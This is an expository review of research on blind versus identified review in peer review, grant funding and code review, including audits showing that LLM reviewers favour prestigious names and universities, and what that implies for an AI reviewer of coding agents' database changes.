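Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator prefers blind review when most agents have high ability. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, explains that in such a pool incentives matter more than picking out the good projects. When most agents have low ability, selection matters more and the evaluator prefers to be informed. She also prefers blind review when her signal is precise, because knowing the agent's ability then adds little, just as the track record is nearly useless in the worked model above when V is small. She prefers it too when acceptance is worth a great deal to the agent. Taylor and Yildirim apply the analysis to academic refereeing and to whether courts should admit evidence of a defendant's character.

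Droege points out that this evaluator has no room for prejudice, since she learns only the agent's true ability. Droege's own model adds prejudice. An employer chooses between an open audition, which reveals the applicant's ability and gender, and a blind one. The employer values performance and ability but dislikes hiring women, and everybody knows how much. Above a certain level of bias, even this employer prefers the blind audition. Under Droege's assumptions, at the strongest bias the model allows, a highly able woman in an open audition has a 25% chance of the job if she prepares a little and 50% if she prepares a lot, and the extra chance isn't worth the extra work. In a blind audition, only highly able applicants find it worthwhile to prepare a lot, so a fine performance reveals ability without revealing gender. Thorough preparation then gives her a 75% chance, which makes the work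 worthwhile. If the bias is small and most applicants are able, however, a blind audition also attracts applicants of low ability, instead of giving only the able ones a reason to prepare. It also sorts applicants poorly if careless preparation can too easily produce a good performance.

Hiding information can affect effort even when the information isn't about the proposer. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), each agent's pay depends on what observers infer about its ability, so it works to appear able. An agent works harder when observers see a rating based only on its own output than when they see everyone's output. With a single agent, however, effort is highest when observers see its output in full.

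All these models apply only when the proposer can anticipate the review and would rather avoid effort. This describes an academic author well. A coding agent's effort on the fax column would depend on the reviewer's standards only indirectly, for instance if its developers trained it on the reviewer's verdicts, or if a team saw that a trusted model's changes always passed and stopped running the extra tests.

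## Hiding the author's identity from human and AI reviewers

The track-record model did not determine how much weight real reviewers give to a name. Conferences and funding agencies have tested this by showing authors' identities to some reviewers and hiding them from others. The test is easier to run with AI reviewers, because a researcher can submit one paper hundreds of times under different names to a model that keeps no memory of earlier submissions.

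### How much a name changes the verdict

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always let reviewers see who wrote the papers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment that the program chairs ran when they were considering a switch to double-blind review for 2017. They randomly divided the program committee (the researchers who review submissions) into two equal groups. The single-blind group saw names and affiliations, and the double-blind group didn't. The chairs assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers ended up with three reviews instead of four. Everybody read the same anonymized PDF, and the single-blind reviewers saw the names only in the conference's software. The experiment stopped before reviewers began to discuss the papers because the chairs didn't want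 it to change any paper's chance of acceptance.

Seeing author names affected WSDM reviewers even before they began reviewing, when they bid on the papers they wanted to review. Reviewers who could see names bid on 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for blind reviewers, and their bids leaned slightly toward prestigious institutions. After adjusting for each paper's popularity with blind reviewers, their odds of bidding were 1.13 times as high for papers from the world's top 50 computer science universities, and 1.17 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

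The reviews differed more. Tomkins and colleagues estimated a single-blind reviewer's odds of recommending acceptance (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), holding constant the score that the blind reviewers gave the same paper.

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
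| One of the four companies | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| At least one female author | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

A "famous" author here had at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review, an odds ratio of 1.63 raises the chance to 41%, and one of 2.10 raises it to 47%. The result for women could be due to chance, although it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier studies, some of which weren't experiments. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) gives different odds ratios for the WSDM experiment, 1.76 for famous authors and 1.67 for top institutions, which may come from an earlier write-up of the experiment.

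Reviewers who saw authors' names gave an average score of −2.07 on a scale from −6 to 6, and blind reviewers gave −1.90, a difference that chance could explain. So seeing the names seems to have helped some papers and hurt others, without making reviewers more generous overall.

It is harder to tell how much of this was bias. The blind score is a rough stand-in for a paper's quality, because the correlation between two blind reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. At that level of agreement, about 55% of the variation in the average of two reviews reflects a shared judgment and the rest is individual noise. If famous authors really do write better papers, holding such a noisy score constant would remove only a little over half of the real difference, and the remainder would look like favoritism. Reviewers also got papers partly according to their bids, so a single-blind reviewer may have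 wanted a paper because she knew the author's earlier work. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, points to published criticism of the experiment's design and statistics. In terms of the earlier model, WSDM shows that the weight k on a name is above zero, but not whether it is above 1.

Putting different names on a single manuscript avoids the first problem. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior author's. The text was identical, so the name alone accounts for the gap of 43 percentage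 points between the two named versions. The anonymous version fell in between, as the model would predict, since a blind evaluator assumes an average author. An ideal evaluator would also give the laureate some extra credit, but an experiment with one manuscript can't show how much would be right.

Revealing authors' identities doesn't always help those at the most prestigious institutions. Tomkins and colleagues summarize a trial by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. The type of review made little difference for authors at the top and bottom institutions, but authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were.

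### Whether blinding improves the decisions

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, first hid authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, analyzed 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020, though their main test of blinding compares 2017 with 2018. They ranked each year's papers by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Scores for the top third fell after the switch, while scores for the other two thirds didn't change significantly. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly either. Sun and colleagues counted a paper as accepted unless the conference rejected it outright, which made the acceptance rate about 50%, and they think most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway.

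The evidence that famous authors lost more than others is weaker than this suggests. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship between prestige and scores for 2017 to 2019, and blinding didn't significantly change it. They estimated that the switch lowered scores by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for the most prestigious authors and by 0.20 for the least. They argue that a straight line can miss an effect concentrated among the most prestigious authors. But a significant fall in one group and a nonsignificant fall in another don't show that the two falls differ.

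Their second test checks whether blind reviewers judge papers more accurately. If they do, the papers they reject should turn out to be worse. Sun and colleagues counted the citations each paper received in the two years after it first appeared, and the papers ICLR rejected in 2018 had fewer than those it rejected in 2017. The difference was especially large for papers that went online only after the decision, whose authors reviewers would have had the most trouble identifying.

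Sun and colleagues couldn't do the same for accepted papers, because acceptance itself attracts citations and authors had changed when they posted their work. The share of papers that appeared online only after the decision rose from 12.3% in 2017 to 54.9% in 2018. This change may also have affected the rejected papers. An author with little faith in a paper might wait for the decision before posting it, and such a paper would probably gather few citations whoever reviewed it. Reviewers had rated the late-posted papers about as highly as the papers rejected in 2017, but authors can know of weaknesses that reviewers miss.

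The study compares one year before the change with one year after, so other explanations remain. The new policy may have changed who submitted, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Citations are also a poor measure of novel work, which often takes longer to be recognized. Blind reviewers may have been harder on unusual papers, whose authors could no longer rely on their reputations to get a risky idea accepted.

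ICLR made another change in 2020, when it replaced its ten-point rating scale with a four-value scale. Before the change, a paper ten percentiles lower in author prestige had an acceptance rate about 3 percentage points lower, and afterward the difference was about 1.8 points. A coarse scale may leave reviewers no way to express a slight preference for a familiar name. This is again a comparison between two years, but changing a scale is easier than hiding names.

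*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized study at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where earlier research had found that Black scientists were 55% as likely as White scientists to win research funding between 2000 and 2006. The study used 1,200 real applications from 2014 and 2015, including 400 from Black scientists. Another 400 came from White scientists matched to the first group on earlier review scores, career stage and other features, and the last 400 came from randomly chosen White scientists. Contract staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. Three reviewers scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

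Black applicants' average score, where lower is better, was 4.13 with the original applications and 4.17 with the redacted ones. The average rose from 3.89 to 4.05 for the matched White applicants and from 3.76 to 4.01 for the random White group. Redaction cut the gap between Black and matched White applicants roughly in half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, because White applicants' scores got worse. NIH funds about 11,000 of the 55,000 applications it receives each year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*), so a difference of this size could matter to applicants near the cutoff.

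The statistical support is mixed. Nakamura and colleagues' preregistered test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.17). A later analysis using the random White group did find a significant difference, and Nakamura and colleagues emphasize that the pattern was the same in both comparisons. The halving is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the preregistered test doesn't confirm it.

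Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse scores. Reviewers may have been giving well-known applicants credit for their reputations, which redaction took away. Or redaction may have removed information reviewers needed. For example, a leading user of a technique might have left out details of the method, expecting reviewers to recognize the name. NIH also asks reviewers to consider the investigator and the institution, so identity is relevant to their assessment, even if it is little help in judging whether the proposed experiment is sound. If missing context is the explanation, the effect should fade once applicants know that reviewers won't see their names and write accordingly.

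The results don't point to a simple reaction to race either. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant was Black gave slightly better scores, other things being equal. The reviewers knew they were in a study of anonymization, and some may have wanted not to appear prejudiced.

Redaction took staff two to eight hours per application, and checking took another two to four. For 55,000 applications a year, that would be 220,000 to 660,000 hours of work. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that applicants could redact their own proposals, or that reviewers could judge the science before learning who proposed it.

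### How often reviewers know anyway

Despite this work, reviewers of the redacted NIH applications correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of reviews. The rate was 18.9% for Black applicants and 26.6% for the random White group, which contained more established scientists. Applicants with the strongest reputations were thus somewhat more likely to keep that advantage. But excluding the reviews in which the reviewer had identified the applicant didn't noticeably change the results.

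Le Goues and colleagues collected similar figures at three software conferences in 2016, ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI. The review forms asked reviewers whether they thought they knew who an author was and, if so, to name that person.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| Correct guesses as a share of reviews with any guess | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
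| Papers with at least one correct guess | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

Blinding looks better in the first row than in the third because each paper had at least three reviewers. Most reviews came from people who hadn't identified the authors, but at OOPSLA half the papers had at least one reviewer who had identified an author. One such reviewer has a limited effect if the conference averages separate scores, but can tell the others who wrote the paper if they discuss it.

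The ASE form also asked reviewers what had prompted their guess, and the most common answer was the paper's topic. Other answers were an obvious reference to the authors' own earlier work, data or code, and having read an earlier draft. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than those who called themselves knowledgeable, but not significantly more accurately. A few papers were much easier to identify than the rest. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses, so better instructions to a small number of authors could have helped a lot.

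Reviewers may also infer a famous author from a good paper. PLDI accepted 6.8% of papers for which no reviewer guessed an author, 22.3% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25.0% of those for which every guess was wrong. Since papers with only wrong guesses were accepted at least as often as those with a correct one, correct identification probably wasn't why these papers were accepted. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to guess when they liked the work.

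These figures may understate how often reviewers knew, because a reviewer could leave the question blank. The question may also have prompted reviewers to speculate when they otherwise wouldn't have. Le Goues and colleagues note that they had chaired the review processes and supported double-blind review.

In 2023, ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, asked reviewers more directly whether they knew who the authors were. In about 56% of the 451 reviews that Shah analyzed for later changes, the reviewer had no idea. In 19% the reviewer had a reasonable guess, and in 24% the reviewer knew. Authors were free to post their papers online under their own names. Shah cites earlier research on the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where authors had posted a little over half of the 2019 submissions on the preprint site arXiv, and 21% of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. In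 another study he cites, more than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences searched online for a paper they were assigned.

Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that such leaks affect outcomes by comparing ICLR submissions from 2019 and 2020 that had been posted on arXiv before or during review with those that hadn't. Among papers by the best-known authors, the posted ones had a higher acceptance rate. Among papers by the least-known, the posted ones tended to do worse, though that difference wasn't significant by every measure of reputation. The pattern was stronger among reviewers who reported less experience in the area, which fits the earlier model, where an evaluator who can't examine the work well relies more on the author's record. But authors choose which papers to post early, and a well-known group may post its strongest work first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues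 expressly make no causal claim.

### Giving one paper to an AI reviewer under many names

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They took 330 published economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each. One version was anonymous, twenty carried different authors' names, and six carried different universities' names. Each model rated every version once on a six-point scale, from definite rejection to acceptance without changes, as if reviewing for a leading journal. The table shows how much each label changed the rating compared with the anonymous version.

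| Label on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

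In this table, differences of 0.08 or more are statistically significant and the smaller ones aren't. With GPT-4o mini, a famous man's name raised a paper's rating by more than the 0.30-point gap between papers in journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers in the top 25. LLaMA's differences may be smaller partly because it already rated papers close to the maximum, since its average rating in a related experiment was 5.72 out of 6.

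Claude 3.5 Haiku did not rate papers significantly higher when they carried the name of a famous economist, male or female. But it rated papers higher when they came from MIT, and its penalty for Chulalongkorn, a leading university in Thailand, was the largest of any model's. A developer who tested it only with famous names would have concluded that prestige did not affect its ratings.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a similar audit on 252 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They made versions of each paper, each with one invented author from one of sixteen universities, eight ranked high in international tables and eight ranked low. Nine models reviewed the papers. For each paper, the researchers compared every version from a high-ranked university with every version from a low-ranked one and counted how often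 each got the higher score.

They did this for two kinds of score. The *hard rating* is the whole number the model writes in its review. The model computes a probability for every possible number before writing one, and the *soft rating* is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A model that is 60% likely to write 6 and 40% likely to write 7 has a hard rating of 6 and a soft rating of 6.4. A prestigious label that moves the probabilities to 55% and 45% raises the soft rating to 6.45 but leaves the hard rating at 6.

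The table gives results for papers that ICLR had accepted. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of comparisons the high-ranked university won, and the second is the percentage the low-ranked one won. The rest were ties.

| Model | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | not reported |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | not reported |
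| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 52.8 / 44.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 53.0 / 44.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 52.1 / 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 |

Every model favored the high-ranked universities on both measures. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the soft ratings as evidence of a hidden bias that training has masked in the final answers. But the soft percentages count wins of any size, down to a hundredth of a point. Ministral's 68.6% means the prestigious label usually raised the soft rating, but usually by too little to change the number in the review.

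Authors' careers also affected ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues presented the same author as a senior professor or as an undergraduate, and with 100 publications at leading venues or none. On accepted papers, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small rated the version with 100 publications higher in more than 40% of comparisons. The reverse was rare for every model. Gender had smaller effects, which went in different directions.

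Some preference for a strong record could be rational if it makes reviews more accurate. Macharla Vasu and colleagues give figures for QwQ 32B that allow a rough check against ICLR's own decisions, which are an imperfect standard. With a high-ranked university on the paper, the model rejected 3.2% of the papers ICLR had accepted and accepted 21.4% of those it had rejected. With a low-ranked university, the figures were 7.9% and 17.5%. In a sample of 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers, that comes to 31 disagreements with ICLR for the high-ranked university and 32 for the low-ranked one. The high-ranked university made the model more lenient toward both groups of papers, but not noticeably better at telling them apart.

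The third audit used only GPT-4o-mini, but with far more repetition. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Prestige over merit*) had the model act first as an editor and then as a reviewer for ten *PNAS* papers from the physical, biological and social sciences. Each paper appeared under 40 invented names at each of four universities. Harvard and Stanford were the high-prestige universities, and Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, were the low-prestige ones in the same two states. The researchers ran every combination 50 times, and each paper 50 times anonymously, with each of five prompts, for a total of 402,500 responses.

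In every field, the model gave lower quality scores to papers from the two less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One exception was that a low-prestige affiliation hurt women more than men, in both scores and recommendations. The audit also found that revealing any identity lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The anonymous baseline has only 500 responses per prompt, so the difference amounts to eight or nine recommendations.

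Pataranutaporn and colleagues had found a similar effect in the same model, which gave slightly higher ratings when a name was attached, even an invented one. If an approver behaved this way, hiding the names in only half its cases would favor the other half, so a designer who hides identities should hide all of them.

To find the source of the preference, Howell and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same fictitious authors. The CVs differed greatly between prestigious and less prestigious universities in tenure, productivity and impact, which exaggerated the real differences and in some cases reversed them. This is some evidence on the question WSDM left open, because an evaluator with mistaken beliefs about what an affiliation predicts is unlikely to give it the right weight.

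### Explanations as evidence of bias

Designers often ask an AI judge to explain its verdict, and those explanations sometimes show signs of favoritism. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a review from Gemini that listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Another review treated an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University as a good sign. A few instead gave an author from a less-known university the benefit of the doubt because the paper might be their first.

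Other reviews mentioned the affiliation neutrally or not at all. DeepSeek's R1 models generally mentioned it without judgment, yet their ratings still favored the high-ranked universities. A comment like the one about Lagos shows an auditor that the label entered the model's reasoning, but the lack of such a comment is very little evidence that it didn't, because the model can change its rating without saying why.

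An audit therefore has to compare verdicts on identical work under different labels. For the reviewer of database changes, a company could take past changes, present each one under two proposers' names, and count the verdicts that differ. It would need many changes to tell bias from chance. Suppose the reviewer behaved like Ministral on accepted papers, where the hard rating favored the high-ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and the low-ranked one in 1.5%. With 100 changes, the company would expect about four differences in one direction and one or two in the other, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 independent changes, it would expect 43 and 15, which chance would hardly ever produce.

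### Whether reasoning models resist

*Reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, did not consistently show smaller affiliation gaps than other models in the 2025 results from Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The reasoning model QwQ 32B had the second-largest gap in hard ratings of the nine models, at 12.9 percentage points on accepted papers. The two DeepSeek R1 distills, smaller models that learned from the output of the reasoning model R1, were in the middle, with gaps of about 4 points. In soft ratings, they had the smallest gaps of the seven models with such figures, at 8 to 9 points.

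The closest to a controlled comparison is between the distill based on Llama 8B and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The distill's gap was larger in hard ratings (4.1 points against 0.5) and smaller in soft ratings (8.3 against 16.7). Its hard ratings also differed far more often in both directions, so its chain of thought may have added variation without much reducing the preference. Three reasoning models from one audit are too few to support a stronger conclusion. All three audits tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the effects could be quite different in size in the models companies were using as reviewers in 2026.

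### Recognizing an author without a name

Deleting names from an AI reviewer's input takes almost no staff time, unlike the NIH's redaction, but Howell and colleagues found that it wasn't enough to hide who wrote a paper. After they removed the authors' names and the journal's identifiers from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini could still name who wrote six of them, even though it had no internet access and the published versions came out after its training data ended. Preprints, working papers and press coverage had apparently put the titles and authors' names into the training data. Howell and colleagues then altered the titles and abstracts and checked again until the model could no longer identify anybody.

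Human reviewers recognize work they have read or heard about, and a large language model has read far more than any human reviewer. The risk of recognition should be greatest for well-publicized papers, whose authors are often the most prestigious. A reviewer is very unlikely to have seen a private database change before, since nobody has written about it in public, though the company's own records may still name the model that proposed it.

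## What reviewers lose when context is withheld

Hiding an author's name prevents reviewers from using it to look up other information. Suppose a referee for a machine-learning conference receives an anonymous paper claiming that a new training method cuts a model's error rate by a fifth. If she knew who wrote it, she could read what else they had published about the method. Without the names, some of her usual checks take longer and others become impossible.

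### Checks that need a name

Blinding interferes least with checking whether a result is new, because a referee can search by topic and it doesn't matter who published the result first. But if she finds a paper from last year that describes the same method with nearly the same tables, the submission could be plagiarism or the authors' own work under a new title. She can't tell which without asking somebody who knows the authors' names.

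Overlapping submissions are harder to catch when referees don't know who wrote them. Authors might split one project into three papers and send them all to the same conference. None is public yet, so a search won't find them, and three referees may each give the authors credit for the same idea. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tightened its rules for 2026 to count every submission by the same author as prior work and require related submissions to cite and discuss each other. Authors must also attach anonymized copies, so the referee can read the overlapping paper without learning who wrote it. Authors who break the rule may have all their submissions rejected. Referees still depend on authors to declare the overlap, and only the organizers, who know who submitted what, can notice a missing declaration.

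Blinding can also hide the fact that a submission cites its authors' own work. ICML asks authors to refer to their earlier papers in the third person wherever possible, so that "we showed" becomes "Lee and Park showed". This lets the referee find and read the earlier paper, which she couldn't do if the reference were blanked out. But suppose Lee and Park reported the same improvement two years ago. Two laboratories may have got the method to work, or Lee and Park may have written both papers, perhaps with the same programming error each time. The referee can't tell which, and she may count one group's evidence as if it came from two.

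She also can't see who paid for the work. If the method runs best on one company's chips and that company funded the research, she would want to look harder at the comparison with rival chips. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, disclosures of this kind go to the program chairs, who run the review, and to an integrity chair, but not to reviewers or the area chairs who supervise them. If the program chairs decide that a conflict matters for an informed evaluation, they may pass on limited details while keeping the authors anonymous. Accepted papers must include a short statement about funding and conflicts, so readers may learn something the referee never knew.

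A referee who doesn't know who wrote a paper can't withdraw over a conflict of interest, such as the author being her friend or former student, so the organizers have to prevent the match. ICML has people declare their conflicts in their profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles its submissions. They can make a sensitive personal conflict visible only to the program chairs, who may ask the integrity chair to look into it confidentially if they doubt it. The *Reviewer Guidelines* for ICANN, a conference on neural networks, list avoiding accidental conflicts as a benefit of letting the program chairs know who the authors are.

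In all these arrangements, one person sees the names and another learns only the relevant consequence. A company could do the same for the AI that reviews its database changes. A simple program could compare the author of a change with the author of its tests and tell the reviewer only whether the same model wrote both, which affects how much weight a passing test deserves.

### How well a track record predicts results

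A referee can judge a finished paper by its method and results, but a grant reviewer has to judge work that hasn't been done yet. Whether it gets done depends partly on the applicant, which is a good reason to show the reviewer the applicant's track record, provided that track records predict results.

An analysis of 137,215 standard project grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 tested whether reviewers' scores predicted how many publications and citations each grant later produced. Among grants that the same panel considered in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points on a 100-point ranking, was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. The difference was 15.2% after adjustment for the applicant's earlier publications and how often other researchers had cited them, and still 14.8% after further adjustment for degrees, experience, previous grants,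 institution and demographics.

So about a quarter of the scores' predictive power overlapped with that of the applicant's publication list, which is indirect evidence that the list predicts something. The rest must come from the proposal itself or from things reviewers knew about the applicant that a count of papers and citations doesn't capture. The last adjustments had little effect, which also suggests that the name of the university adds little once reviewers' scores and the publication record are known. Citations are an awkward measure, though, because researchers may cite well-known colleagues partly for being well known, so a record that appears to predict good work could really be predicting attention.

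Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined the 102,740 of these grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, since the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When one grant was drawn from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 334 produced no citations.

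The reviewers who gave those scores could see the applicants' names and records, but this didn't help them much in ranking strong applications. Hiding the records would therefore probably do little harm among those applications, although a formula might use the records better than the reviewers did. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them. Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, so they don't show what applicants with thin records would have achieved.

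### Google's trial of anonymous code review

Grant reviewers and referees mostly judge the work of people outside their own team. At Google, a teammate usually reviews a programmer's changes, and the two can discuss them. That makes Google a good place to study what is lost when reviewers don't know who the author is. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of anonymous review there in 2019.

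Researchers built a browser extension that hid the author's username in Google's code review tool and the related emails. They invited 1,650 engineers, and 439 volunteered. They randomly assigned 330 of the volunteers to review with names hidden and 109 to a control group that saw names as usual. In the first group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 changes, and in the control group, 95 reported on 1,935. Reviewers in the first group could press a button to reveal the name whenever they needed it, and after approving each change they tried to name the author.

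| | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer named the author correctly | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Reviewer was uncertain | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Reviewer named the wrong person | 2.1% | 0.4% |

In a readability review, an engineer certified in a programming language checks that a change follows Google's style and practices for that language. The system picks the reviewer at random from a long queue, so author and reviewer rarely know each other. In ordinary reviews, reviewers could identify the author most of the time, far more often than at the software conferences, where the highest rate of correct guesses was 25.6%. They usually recognized the author from the part of the code that had changed or the kind of change. In about a quarter of the cases, author and reviewer had been in touch, often because the author had written to ask for the review.

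Anonymity didn't clearly slow reviewers down. The typical review time rose from 3.5 minutes before the study to 4.4 during it in the anonymous group, and from 4.1 to 4.5 in the control group. Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the seniority of the people involved and other factors, found no significant difference between the groups, and concluded that anonymity hadn't substantially changed reviewing speed. They suggested that both groups might have slowed down because they knew they were in a study or were thinking more about authors' identities. But the unadjusted increase was about twice as large in the anonymous group, and the regression they describe has separate terms for group and period, neither of which measures whether one group slowed down more than the other. After the study, 36% of the anonymous group thought anonymity had slowed them down, and 55%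 expected it to do so if Google adopted it permanently.

The researchers measured quality by how often somebody later had to undo an approved change. (They give the follow-up period as 10 months in one place and about 17 in another.) Changes that the anonymous group reviewed during the study were no more likely to be undone than those it had reviewed just before or just after. In the control group the odds rose by 1% to 2%, a statistically significant but small increase. Murphy-Hill and colleagues infer that anonymous review was at least as good. Of the 198 reviewers who described the main benefit of anonymity, a third mentioned more thorough reviews, since they could no longer assume that the author was an expert.

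Of the reviewers who couldn't see names, 31% thought this had made their reviews fairer, and 66% saw no effect. Code authors, who didn't know whether their reviewer could see their name, noticed no difference in ordinary reviews, where about 93% in both groups felt treated as fairly as they expected. In readability reviews, 17.1% of authors in the control group felt treated more fairly than expected, compared with 6.5% of those whose reviewer couldn't see their name. This gap is weak evidence against anonymity, because the figure for reviewers outside the study was 9.5%. The control group's reviewers seem to have been unusually considerate, perhaps because they knew they were being studied.

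Of 233 reviewers who described the main drawback of not knowing who the author was, 48% mentioned missing context, such as why the author was making the change, how urgent it was or how well the author knew that code. Another 21% found it harder to settle a point with a quick conversation. Some couldn't tell how much to explain, because a new employee needs explanations that a veteran doesn't.

Reviewers revealed the name in only 47 reports, about 1% of those with usable records. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with reputation. One reviewer had to approve a change that added someone to the list of people in charge of the code, but the extension had hidden that person's name. A reviewer can't responsibly approve access for an unnamed person. In such cases the identity is part of the work under review, and an AI reviewer would need it too, for instance to check that an agent hadn't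 given itself new permissions.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues make three recommendations to organizations that adopt anonymous review:

- Show the author's time zone, so that reviewers can plan when to respond.
- Let reviewers reveal the name in an emergency, an option that 52% of participants considered essential.
- Reveal the author after approval, so that people still learn what their colleagues are working on.

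They also suggest starting with changes where the reviewer would know little about the background anyway, such as contributions from newcomers to an open-source project.

The experiment didn't measure whether anonymity reduced bias, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues thought would need a larger study. They argue that anonymous review is inherently fairer because it leaves out irrelevant personal details. That is less convincing for ordinary reviews, where reviewers named the author three times out of four. This also weakens the evidence that anonymity has few drawbacks, since most of these reviewers still had the information the extension was meant to hide. In 2022, Murphy-Hill reported in *Using research to make code review more equitable* that Google's review tool could show an anonymous animal in place of the author's name. Google was still testing whether this would narrow demographic gaps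 in how much needless conflict authors faced in review. It estimated that the excess conflict took up more than 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day.

### Reading a scan with the patient's history

At Google, anonymity removed useful background because that background came with the name. Medical images allow a cleaner test, since a researcher can show a radiologist the same X-ray with or without the patient's symptoms. A common worry is that a radiologist who knows the patient has a cough may mistake a harmless shadow for pneumonia.

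*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviews 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests both with and without clinical information. Overall, readers were more accurate with the information, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any study. In some studies they caught more disease without raising more false alarms, so the information did more than make them readier to report something. The gain was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six where researchers had made up plausible details. Information written for an experiment may be tidier and more helpful than what a busy doctor puts on a request form.

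Later reviews mostly agree that clinical information helps radiologists. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes Kehn Yapp and colleagues' review of 22 studies. Fifteen found better performance with a clinical history, six found no significant change and one found worse performance. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and also concluded that the information helps.

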